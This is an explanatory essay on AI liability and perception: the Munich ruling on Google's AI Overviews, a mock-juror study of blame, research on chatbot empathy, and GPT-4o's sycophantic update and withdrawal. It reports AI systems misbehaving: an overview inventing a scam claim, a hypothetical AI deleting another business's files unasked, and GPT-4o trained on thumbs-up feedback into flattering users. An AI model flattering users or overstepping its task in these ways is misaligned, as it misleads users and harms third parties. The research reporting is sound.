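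The publisher's lawyers emailed a complaint to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they filled in. Eight days later a search still produced similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The overview eventually changed to include a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

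Under German law, search engines normally have to act only when someone alerts them to an obvious violation, because nobody could check every page on the web. Google claimed this protection, arguing that the overview merely displayed other people's information. The court disagreed because the overview had its own wording and structure, and contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google could have compared the overview with those pages without contacting anyone. Google had also introduced the AI and alone could influence its algorithms, so the court treated the statements as Google's own.

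Google's lawyers also argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI-generated information blindly. The court accepted that this might be true but did not think it excused Google. Newspapers are liable for a false headline even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the front page. The court added that a summary would have little use if readers had to check every link behind it.

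One of the court's points was that the overview had contained no hint that it might be unreliable. A company could respond by adding a prominent warning, which costs far less than making the summary accurate. Going by the headline argument, a warning would probably not be enough, but the court did not have to decide this.

The judges also worried about leaving victims without a remedy. The publisher could not sue the linked websites, because they had not made the false claims, and if Google had to act only on obvious errors, nobody would answer for the less obvious ones. This resembles Matthias's responsibility gap, and the court closed it in a way he did not consider. The publisher wanted an order for Google to stop, which does not require fault under German law, so the court could hold Google responsible without deciding whether it had been careless.

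The ruling is narrower than some headlines suggest. It is an interim injunction with no damages, though each breach could cost Google up to €250,000. The court also rejected some of the publisher's requests. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary and the liability theory unusual. But a Hamburg court had already barred xAI from spreading a false statement that its chatbot Grok had posted about a German association, according to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI*. Google announced an appeal and said the case concerned "specific and narrow errors", according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026).

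Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court reached a different result. A perfume company had complained that AI Overviews directed shoppers to cheaper "scent twins" of its products. The court held that Google was not using the company's trademarks in its own advertising, since users would understand the text as a summary of other websites. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, treats the two decisions as opposing views of what a search engine is. *KI Flash* (2026), by the law firm SKW Schwarz, finds them compatible. This seems the better reading, because the Berlin summary stayed close to its sources and linked every statement to one, while the Munich summary contained an invented connection and advice on what to do about it.

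### Asking jurors to blame the AI, then taking it away

Judges explain in writing why a company is responsible for what its machine says, but American jurors usually just assign percentages of fault on a form that never lists the AI. Any blame they would have placed on the AI has to go elsewhere. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to find out where it goes, using 199 online participants in the United States as mock jurors.

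Each participant judged two of four stories, all with a loss of $100,000. In one, a fan cloned an influencer's voice, and a scammer used a recording to convince her husband that kidnappers had taken her. In another, a man with a kidney condition ignored an AI's warning to see a doctor and followed a friend's advice to fast. In a third, an editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to an AI, which later reproduced long passages for strangers. In the fourth, a restaurant owner asked an AI to fix his slow website, and it deleted another business's files from their shared server. In every story, the company that deployed the AI had also developed it.

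The researchers first taught participants what counts as legal fault. The party must have shown a lack of reasonable care, the harm would probably not have happened otherwise, and this kind of harm must have been foreseeable. Participants then went through three phases:

1. They divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI.
2. They learned that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and divided the 100% again among the other three.
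3. They learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and divided the fault a third time while a calculator showed who would pay what.

Of the 190 people who passed the attention checks in both of their stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault at least once. People blamed the AI much more often when the company's product had contributed to the harm. They gave it some fault in about 40% of judgments on the leaked novel and 37% on the deleted files, compared with 16% on the fake kidnapping and 10% on the diet.

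Some of these jurors thought of the AI as acting for itself. One gave it 65% of the fault for deleting data "without checking with anyone first" and would not blame the company separately. Another gave it 35% but reasoned that the AI could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it.

The jurors' judgments of the three human and corporate parties broadly followed the Path Model of Blame. In the second phase, when one party had a greater obligation or capacity to prevent the harm than another, jurors gave it at least as much fault as the other in 84% of comparisons. The model was less useful for predicting how much fault they would assign. When a juror had described two parties in identical terms, their shares of fault were within 10 points of each other only 37% of the time.

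### Two ways to count leaked blame

Blame leakage occurs when the AI's share of the fault moves to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. Whether a shift counts as leakage depends on where that share should have gone. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with three jurors who judged the leaked novel case identically in the first phase and differently in the second.

| Division of fault (%) | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
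|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors, first phase | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Juror A, second phase | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Juror B, second phase | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Juror C, second phase | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

The absolute measure assumes that the deployer should take on the AI's entire share, which gives 10, 55 and 35. Juror A did this, so nothing leaked. Juror B gave the victim 2 extra points and the user 6, a leak of 8. Juror C gave the victim 15 extra points and the user 10, a leak of 25. That is more than the AI's original 15 points because Juror C also took 10 points off the deployer.

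The proportional measure assumes that removing the AI should leave the ratios between the other parties' shares unchanged. Those shares came to 85, so multiplying each by 100/85 gives 11.8 for the victim, 47.1 for the deployer and 41.2 for the user. Juror B's answer matches these figures after rounding, so it shows no leak on this measure. Juror C gave the victim about 13 points too many and the user about 4 too many, a leak of 17.

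Jurors had given the AI some fault in 97 judgments. By the absolute measure, fault leaked in 71 of these (73%): to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. By the proportional measure, fault leaked in 26 of 95 (27%). That measure excludes two judgments in which jurors had given the AI all the fault, because there were no other shares to scale up. Both counts ignore changes of up to one point or a tenth of the AI's share, whichever is larger.

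The absolute measure is right if the AI is like the company's employee. In a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, a jury gave an employee 19% of the fault and the employer 45%, and the court held the employer responsible for all 64%. The proportional measure is right if the AI is more like an insolvent defendant. A California court dealing with insolvent defendants scaled up the remaining shares of 10% and 40% to 20% and 80%. Juror B therefore assigned the company 8 points too little fault if the employee comparison is better, but treated everyone fairly if the insolvency comparison is better.

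The employee comparison has strong support. Schneier argues that AI agents are agents of whoever deploys them, and that a company that would be responsible for a human writer's errors should be responsible for an AI's. But the restaurant owner also gave the AI a task, and one could say that it was working for him when it deleted the files. On that view, some of the blame that reached users belonged with them. The same reasoning doesn't blame the victims, who neither supplied the AI nor put it to work, though some had been careless themselves.

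The proportional measure also has a flaw, because it misses leakage when a juror gives the company no blame. The juror who gave the AI 65% and would not blame the company separately seems to have given the company 0%. Scaling up would keep the company at 0% and move all 65 points to the victim and the user. The measure would therefore record no leakage, even though this juror's view of the AI as independent would help the company most.

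The 27% figure is safer for claims about how jurors think. Removing the AI has to raise somebody's share, and many of the jurors behind the 73% may have done little more than rescale the remaining shares. The 73% figure is better for estimating how often victims and users would do worse than under a rule that held the deployer responsible for its AI. Neither figure shows what happens in a real trial, because jurors there never see the AI on the form, and the experiment had no group that judged the stories without the AI listed from the start. Some participants may also have changed their minds between phases.

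### Seeing a mind in everyday AI

Nguyen and colleagues found little sign that people who see minds in machines blame them more. At the end of the study, participants rated the AI systems they used in daily life for agency and experience. The correlation with the fault they had given the AI was 0.12 for agency and 0.11 for experience, and either could easily have been due to chance. The margins of error rule out a correlation above about 0.26.

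Joo's first study, by contrast, did find a link between seeing a mind in the AI and holding it responsible. Both findings can be right, because Joo asked about the AI in the story and Nguyen and colleagues asked about the AI in people's own lives. Someone may see no mind in the program that drafts their emails but quite a lot in one that deletes a business's records unasked. The legal training may also have made participants think about care and foreseeability instead of minds. And 66% of them gave everyday AI the lowest possible rating for experience, which left little variation for detecting a correlation.

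### What the rules would encourage companies to do

If Air Canada had won, companies could have escaped liability by replacing staff with chatbots. As Schneier points out, they would have had two reasons to do so, since AI is also cheaper. The tribunal and the Munich court both removed the liability advantage, but their rulings give companies different reasons to be careful.

Under the tribunal's rule, a company pays for a chatbot's wrong answer if it failed to take reasonable care. This gives companies a reason to check their chatbots against their own policies, which Air Canada could have done cheaply. But few customers will go to a tribunal over C$650, so a company that considered only the awards it had to pay might find it cheaper to lose occasionally than to test thoroughly. Bad publicity probably matters more to an airline than these awards do.

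The Munich court thought it might be reasonable for Google's duty to check a summary to begin only when someone complains, but it would not limit the duty to obvious errors. Grünecker expects this part of the ruling to matter more to search companies than the question of whose words the summaries are. It also warns that making companies liable for every generated answer could encourage them to remove too much. For example, Google might stop producing overviews for searches that combine a company's name with "scam", which would also remove overviews that warn people about real scams.

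Schneier accepts that the ruling could be devastating for the feature. He cites tests in which about 10% of overviews contained mistakes, and estimates 16,000 wrong summaries per second. That estimate is too high because it assumes that every Google search produces an overview. But the errors can be serious: the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google in Ontario because a summary falsely identified him as a sex offender. Schneier thinks that users and the people they search for would benefit if liability forced Google to make such errors extremely rare.

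Nguyen and colleagues propose changing American law so that anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care is jointly and severally liable for harms with several causes. The victim could then collect everything the defendants owe from any one of them, whereas under proportionate liability each defendant pays only its own share.

By Juror C's figures, the victim is 25% at fault and so can claim at most $75,000 of the $100,000. If the user has no money, proportionate liability gives the victim only the deployer's $30,000 share. Joint and several liability makes the deployer pay the user's $45,000 as well, so the victim gets the full $75,000 and doesn't lose money when blame shifts from the deployer to the user.

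Under proportionate liability, a deployer pays less when more of the blame shifts to its users, and it has little reason to care whether they can pay for the harm they cause. Joint liability makes the deployer bear the risk that they can't, so it has more reason to screen users, build in safeguards and buy insurance. It might also stop offering the product to people it considers risky. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the cost could slow smaller companies, but think the stronger incentive to prevent harm justifies it.

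The proposal would not help with blame that leaks to the victim. Juror C's victim receives $15,000 less than Juror A's under either rule. In states that still follow contributory negligence, a victim with any fault gets nothing, so a single percentage point of leaked blame could defeat a claim. Adding the AI's share of fault to the deployer's, as courts do with employees and employers, would deal with both kinds of leakage, though Nguyen and colleagues stop short of endorsing it.

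Joint liability also creates a threshold, because a deployer with no fault pays nothing but one with 1% may have to pay everyone else's share. The third phase tested whether jurors who knew this would invent a little fault to make sure that the victim got paid. Few did anything like this. Among jurors who learned about one of four rules with a threshold, 10 of 258 judgments crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who did not. One juror cut a victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to preserve the claim, and called it a "small adjustment". Another raised the deployer's fault from 10% to exactly 51%, citing assurances about data safety that the story never mentioned.

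Nguyen and colleagues conclude that jurors are unlikely to abuse the proposed rule. The results are encouraging but not precise enough to settle the question. The estimated effect of joint liability was 0.6 percentage points, with a margin of error reaching 7.5 points. If the true effect were 7.5 points, about one verdict in 13 would change. Participants also didn't know whether the user could pay. Courts usually keep this from jurors too, but real jurors may guess by looking at the defendants.

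The European Union's new Product Liability Directive is stricter. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and according to Nguyen and colleagues it applies to AI products released from 9 December 2026. Liability is strict, meaning that the victim does not have to prove negligence. If several businesses are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover all of it from any of them. The directive mainly covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would do little for a publisher that a search engine had called a scam.

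Strict liability encourages a company to prevent harm wherever prevention costs less than compensation, and to insure against the rest. The company cannot escape liability by showing that it followed good practice, so it has less reason to spend money on merely looking careful. But some companies will pay for failures they could not reasonably have prevented. In 1944 Roger Traynor, a California judge, answered this objection for ordinary products by arguing that the manufacturer can insure itself and spread the cost among its customers.

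None of this settles how a developer and a separate deployer should divide liability. Colorado's new law, which takes effect in January 2027, divides it according to their relative fault, but only in certain discrimination cases. Nguyen and colleagues regard the division in other cases as mostly a matter for contracts, since both parties are usually companies that can negotiate. An airline probably can, but a small shop that rents its chatbot from a large AI company will more likely have to accept the standard terms, which may require it to pay for errors it could not have prevented.

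## Experiments in which chatbots are rated as more compassionate than people

People often praise chatbots for seeming to care. In experiments, participants usually rate sympathetic messages written by chatbots higher than those written by people. But they tend to rate the same message lower if they think an AI wrote it, and when given a choice, they tend to prefer hearing from a person.

### ChatGPT and the crisis volunteers

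*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments with 556 participants in total. The researchers wrote ten short first-person accounts, five of happy experiences and five of painful ones. For each account, participants read one reply by a human and one by ChatGPT, rated both for compassion from 1 to 5, then picked the better one.

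The first two experiments selected replies in a way that favored the human writers. Ten people recruited online answered all ten accounts, and a panel of graduate students and research assistants ranked the writers for compassion. The experiments used only the top five writers' replies, but used ChatGPT's replies without any selection.

In the first experiment, participants did not know who had written each reply. They rated the AI's replies 4.08 on average and the human ones 3.50, an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.73. This measure divides the difference between the averages by the spread of the scores, and by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

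In the second experiment, the researchers told about half of the 197 participants which reply came from the AI. The AI's compassion rating was 0.65 points higher than the human writers' among participants who weren't told, and 0.27 points higher among those who were. In the third experiment, five volunteers from a Toronto crisis line replaced the selected writers. Without labels, the AI led by 0.83 points and participants picked its reply 74% of the time. With labels, it led by 0.38 points and they picked its reply 62% of the time. In the fourth, everyone saw the labels, and the AI's replies were still rated higher than the volunteers', at 3.91 to 3.41.

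Disclosure therefore cut the AI's lead by more than half but did not remove it. Both replies carried a label, so the gap may have narrowed because the AI's score fell, the human's score rose, or both.

The comparison with crisis volunteers is weaker than it sounds. There were only five volunteers, and they were trained for telephone calls, in which they can ask questions and use their tone of voice. Half of the accounts described happy events, which crisis-line training does little to prepare people for. Raters found the volunteers' replies no more compassionate than those of the selected amateurs. The raters were also judging replies written to other people.

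Still, much other research points the same way. The review *AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026) found that all 19 effect sizes favoured AI, with a pooled estimate of 0.54 on a scale very similar to Cohen's d, according to *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026).

Gueorguieva and colleagues also found that a typical AI reply restates the person's problem, reassures them that their feelings make sense, and then gives advice or information. About 90% of the AI replies in their first study followed this sequence, compared with 61% of the human ones. None of the AI replies in that study mentioned a similar experience of the writer's own, but 17% of the human replies did. In a second sample, taken from the discussion site Reddit, 68% of the comments mentioned one.

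Raters evidently like the formula, but ratings of single replies can't show whether someone who confides in a chatbot every night would tire of seeing it repeated.

Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, finds the AI's success fairly mundane. In *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (Thornton, 2026), he compares it to the wisdom of crowds, in which the average of many people's guesses is more accurate than most individual guesses. A language model learns from the consoling words of a vast number of people, and its output lacks much of their individual clumsiness.

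### What an AI label costs

The label effect is the change in a rating caused by telling people that a text came from an AI or a human. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) measured it in two experiments with 2,280 people. Participants read four exchanges in which a patient asked about topics such as colonoscopy or giving up smoking. Everyone read the same answers, which ChatGPT had drafted and a physician had edited. The researchers attributed these answers to a physician, an AI chatbot, or a physician working with AI.

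In the first experiment, participants rated the answers as less empathic (d = 0.27) and less reliable (d = 0.28) under the AI label than under the physician label. Adding a physician to the AI label did not raise these ratings. The label did not affect how easy participants found the answers to understand, so they were not rating the AI-labelled answers lower on every measure.

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) found the same effect across nine studies with 6,282 people, reported in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*. Participants described emotional situations of their own, and an AI wrote every reply. Those who thought a human had answered found the reply more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading it. If they suspected that the human had used AI, their ratings fell. The headline of a news release on Scimex, *AI chatbots can be comforting,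 but only if we think they're human*, overstates this result, because the study found that the AI label made replies less comforting, not that it removed all comfort.

People can prefer AI replies and also penalise them. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) showed this in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* by varying the real author and the stated author separately. Their 1,454 participants each read a question from a medical forum on Reddit with one reply, written by either a physician or ChatGPT. The table shows the average empathy ratings on a scale of 1 to 5.

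| Real author | Participants told "physician" | Participants told "chatbot" |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician | 2.58 | 2.33 |

Under either label, ChatGPT's replies scored about one point higher than the physicians'. The chatbot label lowered a reply's score by about 0.3 points, whoever wrote it. When the labels were accurate, ChatGPT scored 3.30 and the physicians 2.58. This lead of 0.72 is the average advantage of ChatGPT's wording, 1.02, minus the average penalty for the chatbot label, 0.30. Reis and colleagues kept the text the same, so they measured only the label penalty. Ovsyannikova and colleagues compared different texts and found that ChatGPT's had an advantage, which shrank when the labels were visible.

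The AI's lead can disappear if the human replies are good enough or if labeling replies as human or AI affects readers enough. Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people felt equally heard by a human and an AI when both were labeled accurately. The physicians in the study by Ruben and colleagues were answering strangers on a public forum, and readers found their replies rushed. A doctor writing to a regular patient would probably do better.

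It is also uncertain how much the "chatbot" label lowered ratings in that study. The researchers excluded people who misremembered the stated author, among others, and the final sample had 978 people who had been told "physician" but only 476 told "chatbot". If more people dropped out of the sample under one label than the other, the remaining groups may have differed in their attitudes to AI.

*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments in which an AI label had a weaker effect on ratings. Participants rated advice to a friend whose relationship was in trouble. In the first experiment, with 641 people, the label had no significant effect on any measure. In the second, with 500 people, the label was repeated on every page, and advice with the AI label scored lower for quality (d = 0.26) and for seeming to share the friend's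 emotions (d = 0.21). It did not score significantly lower for seeming to understand those emotions or to want to help.

These results look more like a small label effect than no effect. Even in the first experiment, both AI and human texts averaged lower on all four measures when labeled as AI than when labeled as human. Nearly a third of the original participants failed to recall what they were told about the author, so the label was easy to miss. Festor and colleagues suggest that people may also be getting used to AI-generated text. They had also chosen advice that earlier readers thought sounded human, which could have weakened the effect.

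### Choosing a person anyway

In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) ran four studies of whether people choose a human or an AI for empathy, a choice that someone in distress has to make before seeing any reply. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in 20 painful situations, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. Each time, they chose between a deck of cards marked "HUMAN" and one marked "AI", then read and rated a reply that really came from the source they had picked.

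The third study included happy situations and used the replies that Ovsyannikova and colleagues had collected from selected writers and crisis volunteers. In the fourth, participants described six situations from their own lives and chose a source for the reply to each. They later received real replies to one or two of these situations.

Participants chose the human 57.1%, 57.8%, 62.1% and 58.4% of the time in the four studies. The preference was consistent but not overwhelming, and about a quarter of the people in the first and fourth studies chose the AI most of the time. Yet participants rated the AI's replies higher in every study. On a seven-point scale, the AI led by 0.89 points in the first study. Its lead for empathy was 0.18 points in the third study, which used better human replies, and 0.26 in the fourth.

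People rated only the replies they had asked for, so the AI's ratings leave out anyone who always avoided it. In the third study, 13 of the 195 participants never chose it. But most people tried both decks, and if they had cared only about the quality of the replies, they should have chosen the AI more often as they went on.

Wenger and colleagues suggest that this may be part of a general reluctance to rely on algorithms, which other researchers have found with advice on dating and moral dilemmas. Another possible reason is that human sympathy takes effort, which shows that the recipient matters. The results only partly support this second explanation, because participants gave higher ratings to replies that seemed to have taken more effort but thought the AI had put in more effort than the humans. They may have answered as if the AI were a person, or never considered that sympathy takes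 it no effort.

Desmond Ong, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, offers a different explanation in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, arguing that empathy between people builds relationships they can turn to later. One reply from an anonymous student can't build such a relationship, but people may bring habits from their friendships into an experiment. The AI's replies also did not reliably score higher than the better human replies on how authentic they felt or how connected people felt to the responder. Participants may have based their choices on those qualities.

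In the research by Rubin and colleagues, people who wanted emotional engagement consistently chose humans. Some would wait "days or weeks" for a person when a chatbot could answer at once, according to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*.

Praising a reply is different from trusting its source or wanting to use it again. Ruben and colleagues asked people how much they trusted "this response", and when the replies were correctly labelled, ChatGPT's scored 3.58 and the physicians' scored 3.12. Those scores do not mean that these people would trust a chatbot with their next medical problem.

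People's stated attitudes toward a source may not match their behavior. Participants in the second experiment by Reis and colleagues said they were less willing to follow advice with an AI label. But when they could save a link to the service that had supposedly written the advice, 18.5% did so for the AI and 19.3% for the physician, a difference that was not significant. Saving a link is a small commitment, though, and may reflect only curiosity.

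A source that people distrust can still influence them. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (2026), participants talked with a language model that the researchers presented as either an AI or a human. Those who thought it was an AI saw it as less neutral than those who thought it was a human (d = 0.52), but the conversations still weakened their conspiracy beliefs.

### More credit than blame

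People do not seem to praise and blame AI by the same standard. *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023), a study of car warning systems, compared good and bad outcomes. In the main experiment, 746 participants read about a driver at a junction in poor visibility, with another car approaching from the right. An AI assistant could alert the driver by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The cars crashed in some versions, while the driver avoided the accident in others.

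Participants rated responsibility on a scale from −100 to 100. When the assistant was switched on, they rated it 86 points more responsible for a safe outcome than for a crash, while the driver's rating differed by only 3 points. After a crash, the assistant's rating was 68 points below the driver's, but when the driver avoided a crash, the two ratings were roughly equal. Ratings of praise and blame followed the same pattern.

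In Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?*, Bahrami suggests that people relax their standards when nobody is hurt, so they more easily give credit to something that isn't human. After a harm, they want to identify who was responsible and apply a stricter test of what counts as a moral agent. Longin and colleagues also point to research finding that people tend to see human advisers as more responsible for good results than for bad ones.

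A simpler explanation is that the assistant had done nothing wrong. It apparently gave its warning in both versions, which differed in whether the driver avoided the other car. An assistant that gives a correct warning deserves some credit if the warning prevents a crash and little blame if the driver fails to act on it. A story in which the assistant stayed silent or gave a false alarm would help distinguish these explanations. In the bank robbery experiments, where the AI chose to commit the crime, participants blamed it heavily.

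If Bahrami is right, people should find it easy to praise a chatbot for a kind reply, since there is usually no harm to explain. None of these experiments measured whether people also praise the company. Participants in the empathy studies rated the reply or the responder, and Longin and colleagues asked about the driver and the assistant but not the manufacturer.

A company chooses how its model is trained, so it could reasonably take credit for the model's kind manner. But if people see the kindness as the chatbot's own, they might like the chatbot without thinking better of the company, as may have happened with users who called OpenAI's GPT-4o kind. According to Thornton, much of the credit belongs to the people whose words the model learned from.

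An experiment could settle some of this by showing all participants the same compassionate reply, varying whether the chatbot has a name and a personality, and asking them to rate the chatbot and its maker separately. Separate ratings would matter for the same reason as in the research on blame.

### Using the ratings in a clinic or on a helpline

The ratings give clinics a good reason to try using AI to help draft written messages. Ruben and colleagues suggest that doctors could also learn from its phrasing, for example by acknowledging a patient's worry before turning to the test results. The Association for Psychological Science describes a study in which volunteers on a mental health platform received AI suggestions for their messages. The resulting messages often scored higher for empathy than those people wrote alone.

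The ratings do not show that the medical content is correct. Ruben and colleagues did not assess accuracy, and a patient may well trust a warm reply that contains a dangerous mistake. A doctor would have to check each draft, which would reduce the time saved.

Ruben and colleagues also think clinics have an ethical duty to tell patients when a chatbot has helped write a message. Disclosure will probably make the messages seem a little less caring, and results from Reis and colleagues suggest that adding "checked by a doctor" may not prevent this. The effect is too small to justify hiding the AI, especially since patients who merely suspect its use may react the same way.

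These experiments are less useful to a helpline, because the raters were mostly calm people reading one short reply, while a caller in crisis needs someone to notice danger over a whole conversation. Ong warns that validating language "in the wrong context, could actually be very harmful", for instance if a chatbot affirms a suicidal person's reasoning. A reply that makes this mistake could still score highly for compassion.

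Before using a chatbot, a helpline would need evidence about how it affects callers. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite one clinical trial, by Heinz and others in 2025, which suggested that a therapy chatbot can reduce symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders. That evidence is more relevant than empathy ratings, but it applies only to the chatbot in the trial, not to other products a helpline might buy. Thornton doubts that even clear benefits would be enough to justify using a chatbot. He compares empathic AI to a placebo, which can help a patient and still be wrong to prescribe.

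A chatbot may be most useful late at night, when no volunteer is free and a caller would otherwise face a long wait or get no answer. These experiments did not compare the AI's replies with no reply at all. In the choice study, participants picked the AI about four times in ten, so some helpline callers would probably accept a chatbot, but a service that removed the human option would override the preference that people showed more often.

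## GPT-4o, a model its users praised and its maker withdrew

Unlike the people in those experiments, who judged a reply or two from a chatbot they had no history with, many admirers of GPT-4o had talked to it for months. OpenAI released the model in May 2024, and Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, calculates that it was ChatGPT's default for 451 days, longer than any model since the original. Users called it warm, and some called it a friend. OpenAI, its developer and deployer, withdrew it twice. Protests brought it back within days of the first withdrawal but didn't reverse the second, although more people were posting.

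### The update that users liked

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for 25 April 2025 list an update that improved GPT-4o's memory and problem-solving and made "subtle changes to the way it responds". Two days later the company had concluded that something was wrong, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them to please them. Some replies also fuelled anger or encouraged people to act on impulse. OpenAI saw possible risks to users' mental health, including too much emotional reliance on the chatbot.

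OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first explanation, attributes the problem to a focus on short-term feedback, which produced replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". According to the company's longer account, the model writes replies to a prompt during training, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals for qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, and OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

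Users' approval also helped the update through testing. OpenAI gave it to a small number of people, who seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and sided with the users. It later described this as "the wrong call" and promised to block future launches over personality problems even when user tests look good.

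The rollback removed only that update, returning users to an earlier GPT-4o that OpenAI described as more balanced. That version may have flattered them too, since OpenAI wrote that it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while".

### Removed and restored

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT without notice. According to the release notes, GPT-5 simplified ChatGPT into "a single auto-switching system" that would choose a suitable model for each question. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* presents the new model as more accurate and reliable. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, saw some sense in the simplification, because the old menu of models was so confusing that many people never left the default.

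A week before it removed GPT-4o, OpenAI conceded in a post that Willison quotes that the model sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". OpenAI could have presented the removal as a safety measure, but it did not.

Users complained at once. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. Others announced they had cancelled their subscriptions, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*. On 8 August Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Reddit that the company would bring the model back for Plus subscribers and "watch usage" to decide how long to keep it. By 12 August all paying users had it again, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

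OpenAI's Sam Altman said it was a mistake to suddenly remove models that people depended on. TechRadar's *So many ChatGPT users have said they're missing the older GPT-4o model* quotes a post in which he admitted that OpenAI had "underestimated" how much GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's Sam Altman brings back GPT-4o and boosts GPT-5 limits* reports that he was also uneasy about how attached they were. OpenAI said it planned to make GPT-5 warmer, though "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o", according to Search Engine Journal.

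### Routing and retirement

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) announced a change made for safety reasons. When the system detected signs of acute distress, ChatGPT would pass the conversation to a reasoning model, which spends longer on a question before answering. In OpenAI's tests, these models had followed its safety guidelines more consistently. The switch would happen "regardless of which model a person first selected".

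Later that month, people who had chosen GPT-4o objected that ChatGPT was switching some of their messages to another model. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, acknowledged the "strong reactions" and explained that OpenAI was testing the new routing. ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. Because the routing worked message by message, someone who valued GPT-4o as a confidant lost it when they most wanted it. OpenAI kept the routing, and on 3 October it began sending most of the rerouted messages to an updated GPT-5 Instant, a faster model that it said now handled them equally well.

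OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. One reason it gave was that its newer models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, had better personalities and more support for creative work, which it credited to feedback from GPT-4o's users. The other was that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

That figure understates the model's popularity. Only paying customers could select GPT-4o after August, so its share among those customers must have been higher. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, and 0.1% of them would be 700,000 people, although OpenAI did not specify which user count the percentage was based on.

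Fifteen days was also rather short for "plenty of notice". According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could keep using the model in their customised chatbots until 3 April. Programmers could still reach it through the API, the service that connects OpenAI's models to other software. When OpenAI announced the retirement of two more models that May, it gave 30 days' notice for one and 90 for the other.

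OpenAI therefore cited safety as a reason for the April rollback and the September routing, and user protest as its reason for restoring GPT-4o. It justified both removals of the model on product grounds, though safety may also have influenced the retirement. By then the company faced lawsuits over deaths involving ChatGPT, and Wu records that in November 2025 a member of its technical staff had posted, "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon." "Aligned" means behaving as its developers and users would want. The employee later deleted the post, and it may not have reflected the company's view. If OpenAI's leaders did share that view, then for six months after restoring GPT-4o they sold access to a model they considered insufficiently aligned.

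### Whom the protesters blamed

The protesters posted on X under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) draws on 1,482 English posts collected from 381 accounts between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read them all. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work, and 6% did both. One person had named their chatbot Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". Another called GPT-4o a partner in their creative business and said its removal without notice was a huge blow.

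One post asked people not to hate GPT-5, because "It's not its fault that OpenAI is greedy". The writer blamed the company instead of the machine, the reverse of scapegoating. Another post told Altman, "This feels cruel, Sam." OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to be warm, but these users seem to have credited the warmth to GPT-4o and blamed the company only for withdrawing the model.

A handful of quoted posts can't show how common this was, and some users criticized GPT-5 more harshly. One accused it of "consistently deflecting blame, ignoring user emotions". In another complaint, a user conceded that the new model might be smarter but added that "A lot of smart people are assholes".

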